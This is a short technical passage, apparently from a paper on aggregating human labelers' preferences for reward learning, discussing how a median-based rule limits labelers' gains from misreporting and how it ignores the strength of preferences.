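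With limited data the algorithm is only approximately truthful. The possible gain from lying shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes, and depends on how well those comparisons cover the possible policies. The bound on the loss has one term that shrinks like 1/√k, where k is the number of labelers, and another that scales like k/√n. If the coverage stays the same, halving both terms takes four times as many labelers and 64 times as many comparisons from each.

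The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If three labelers give a feature the weights −1, −1 and 5, the average weight is 1, so the average reward is highest when the feature is at its maximum. But the median is −1, so the algorithm sets the feature to its minimum.
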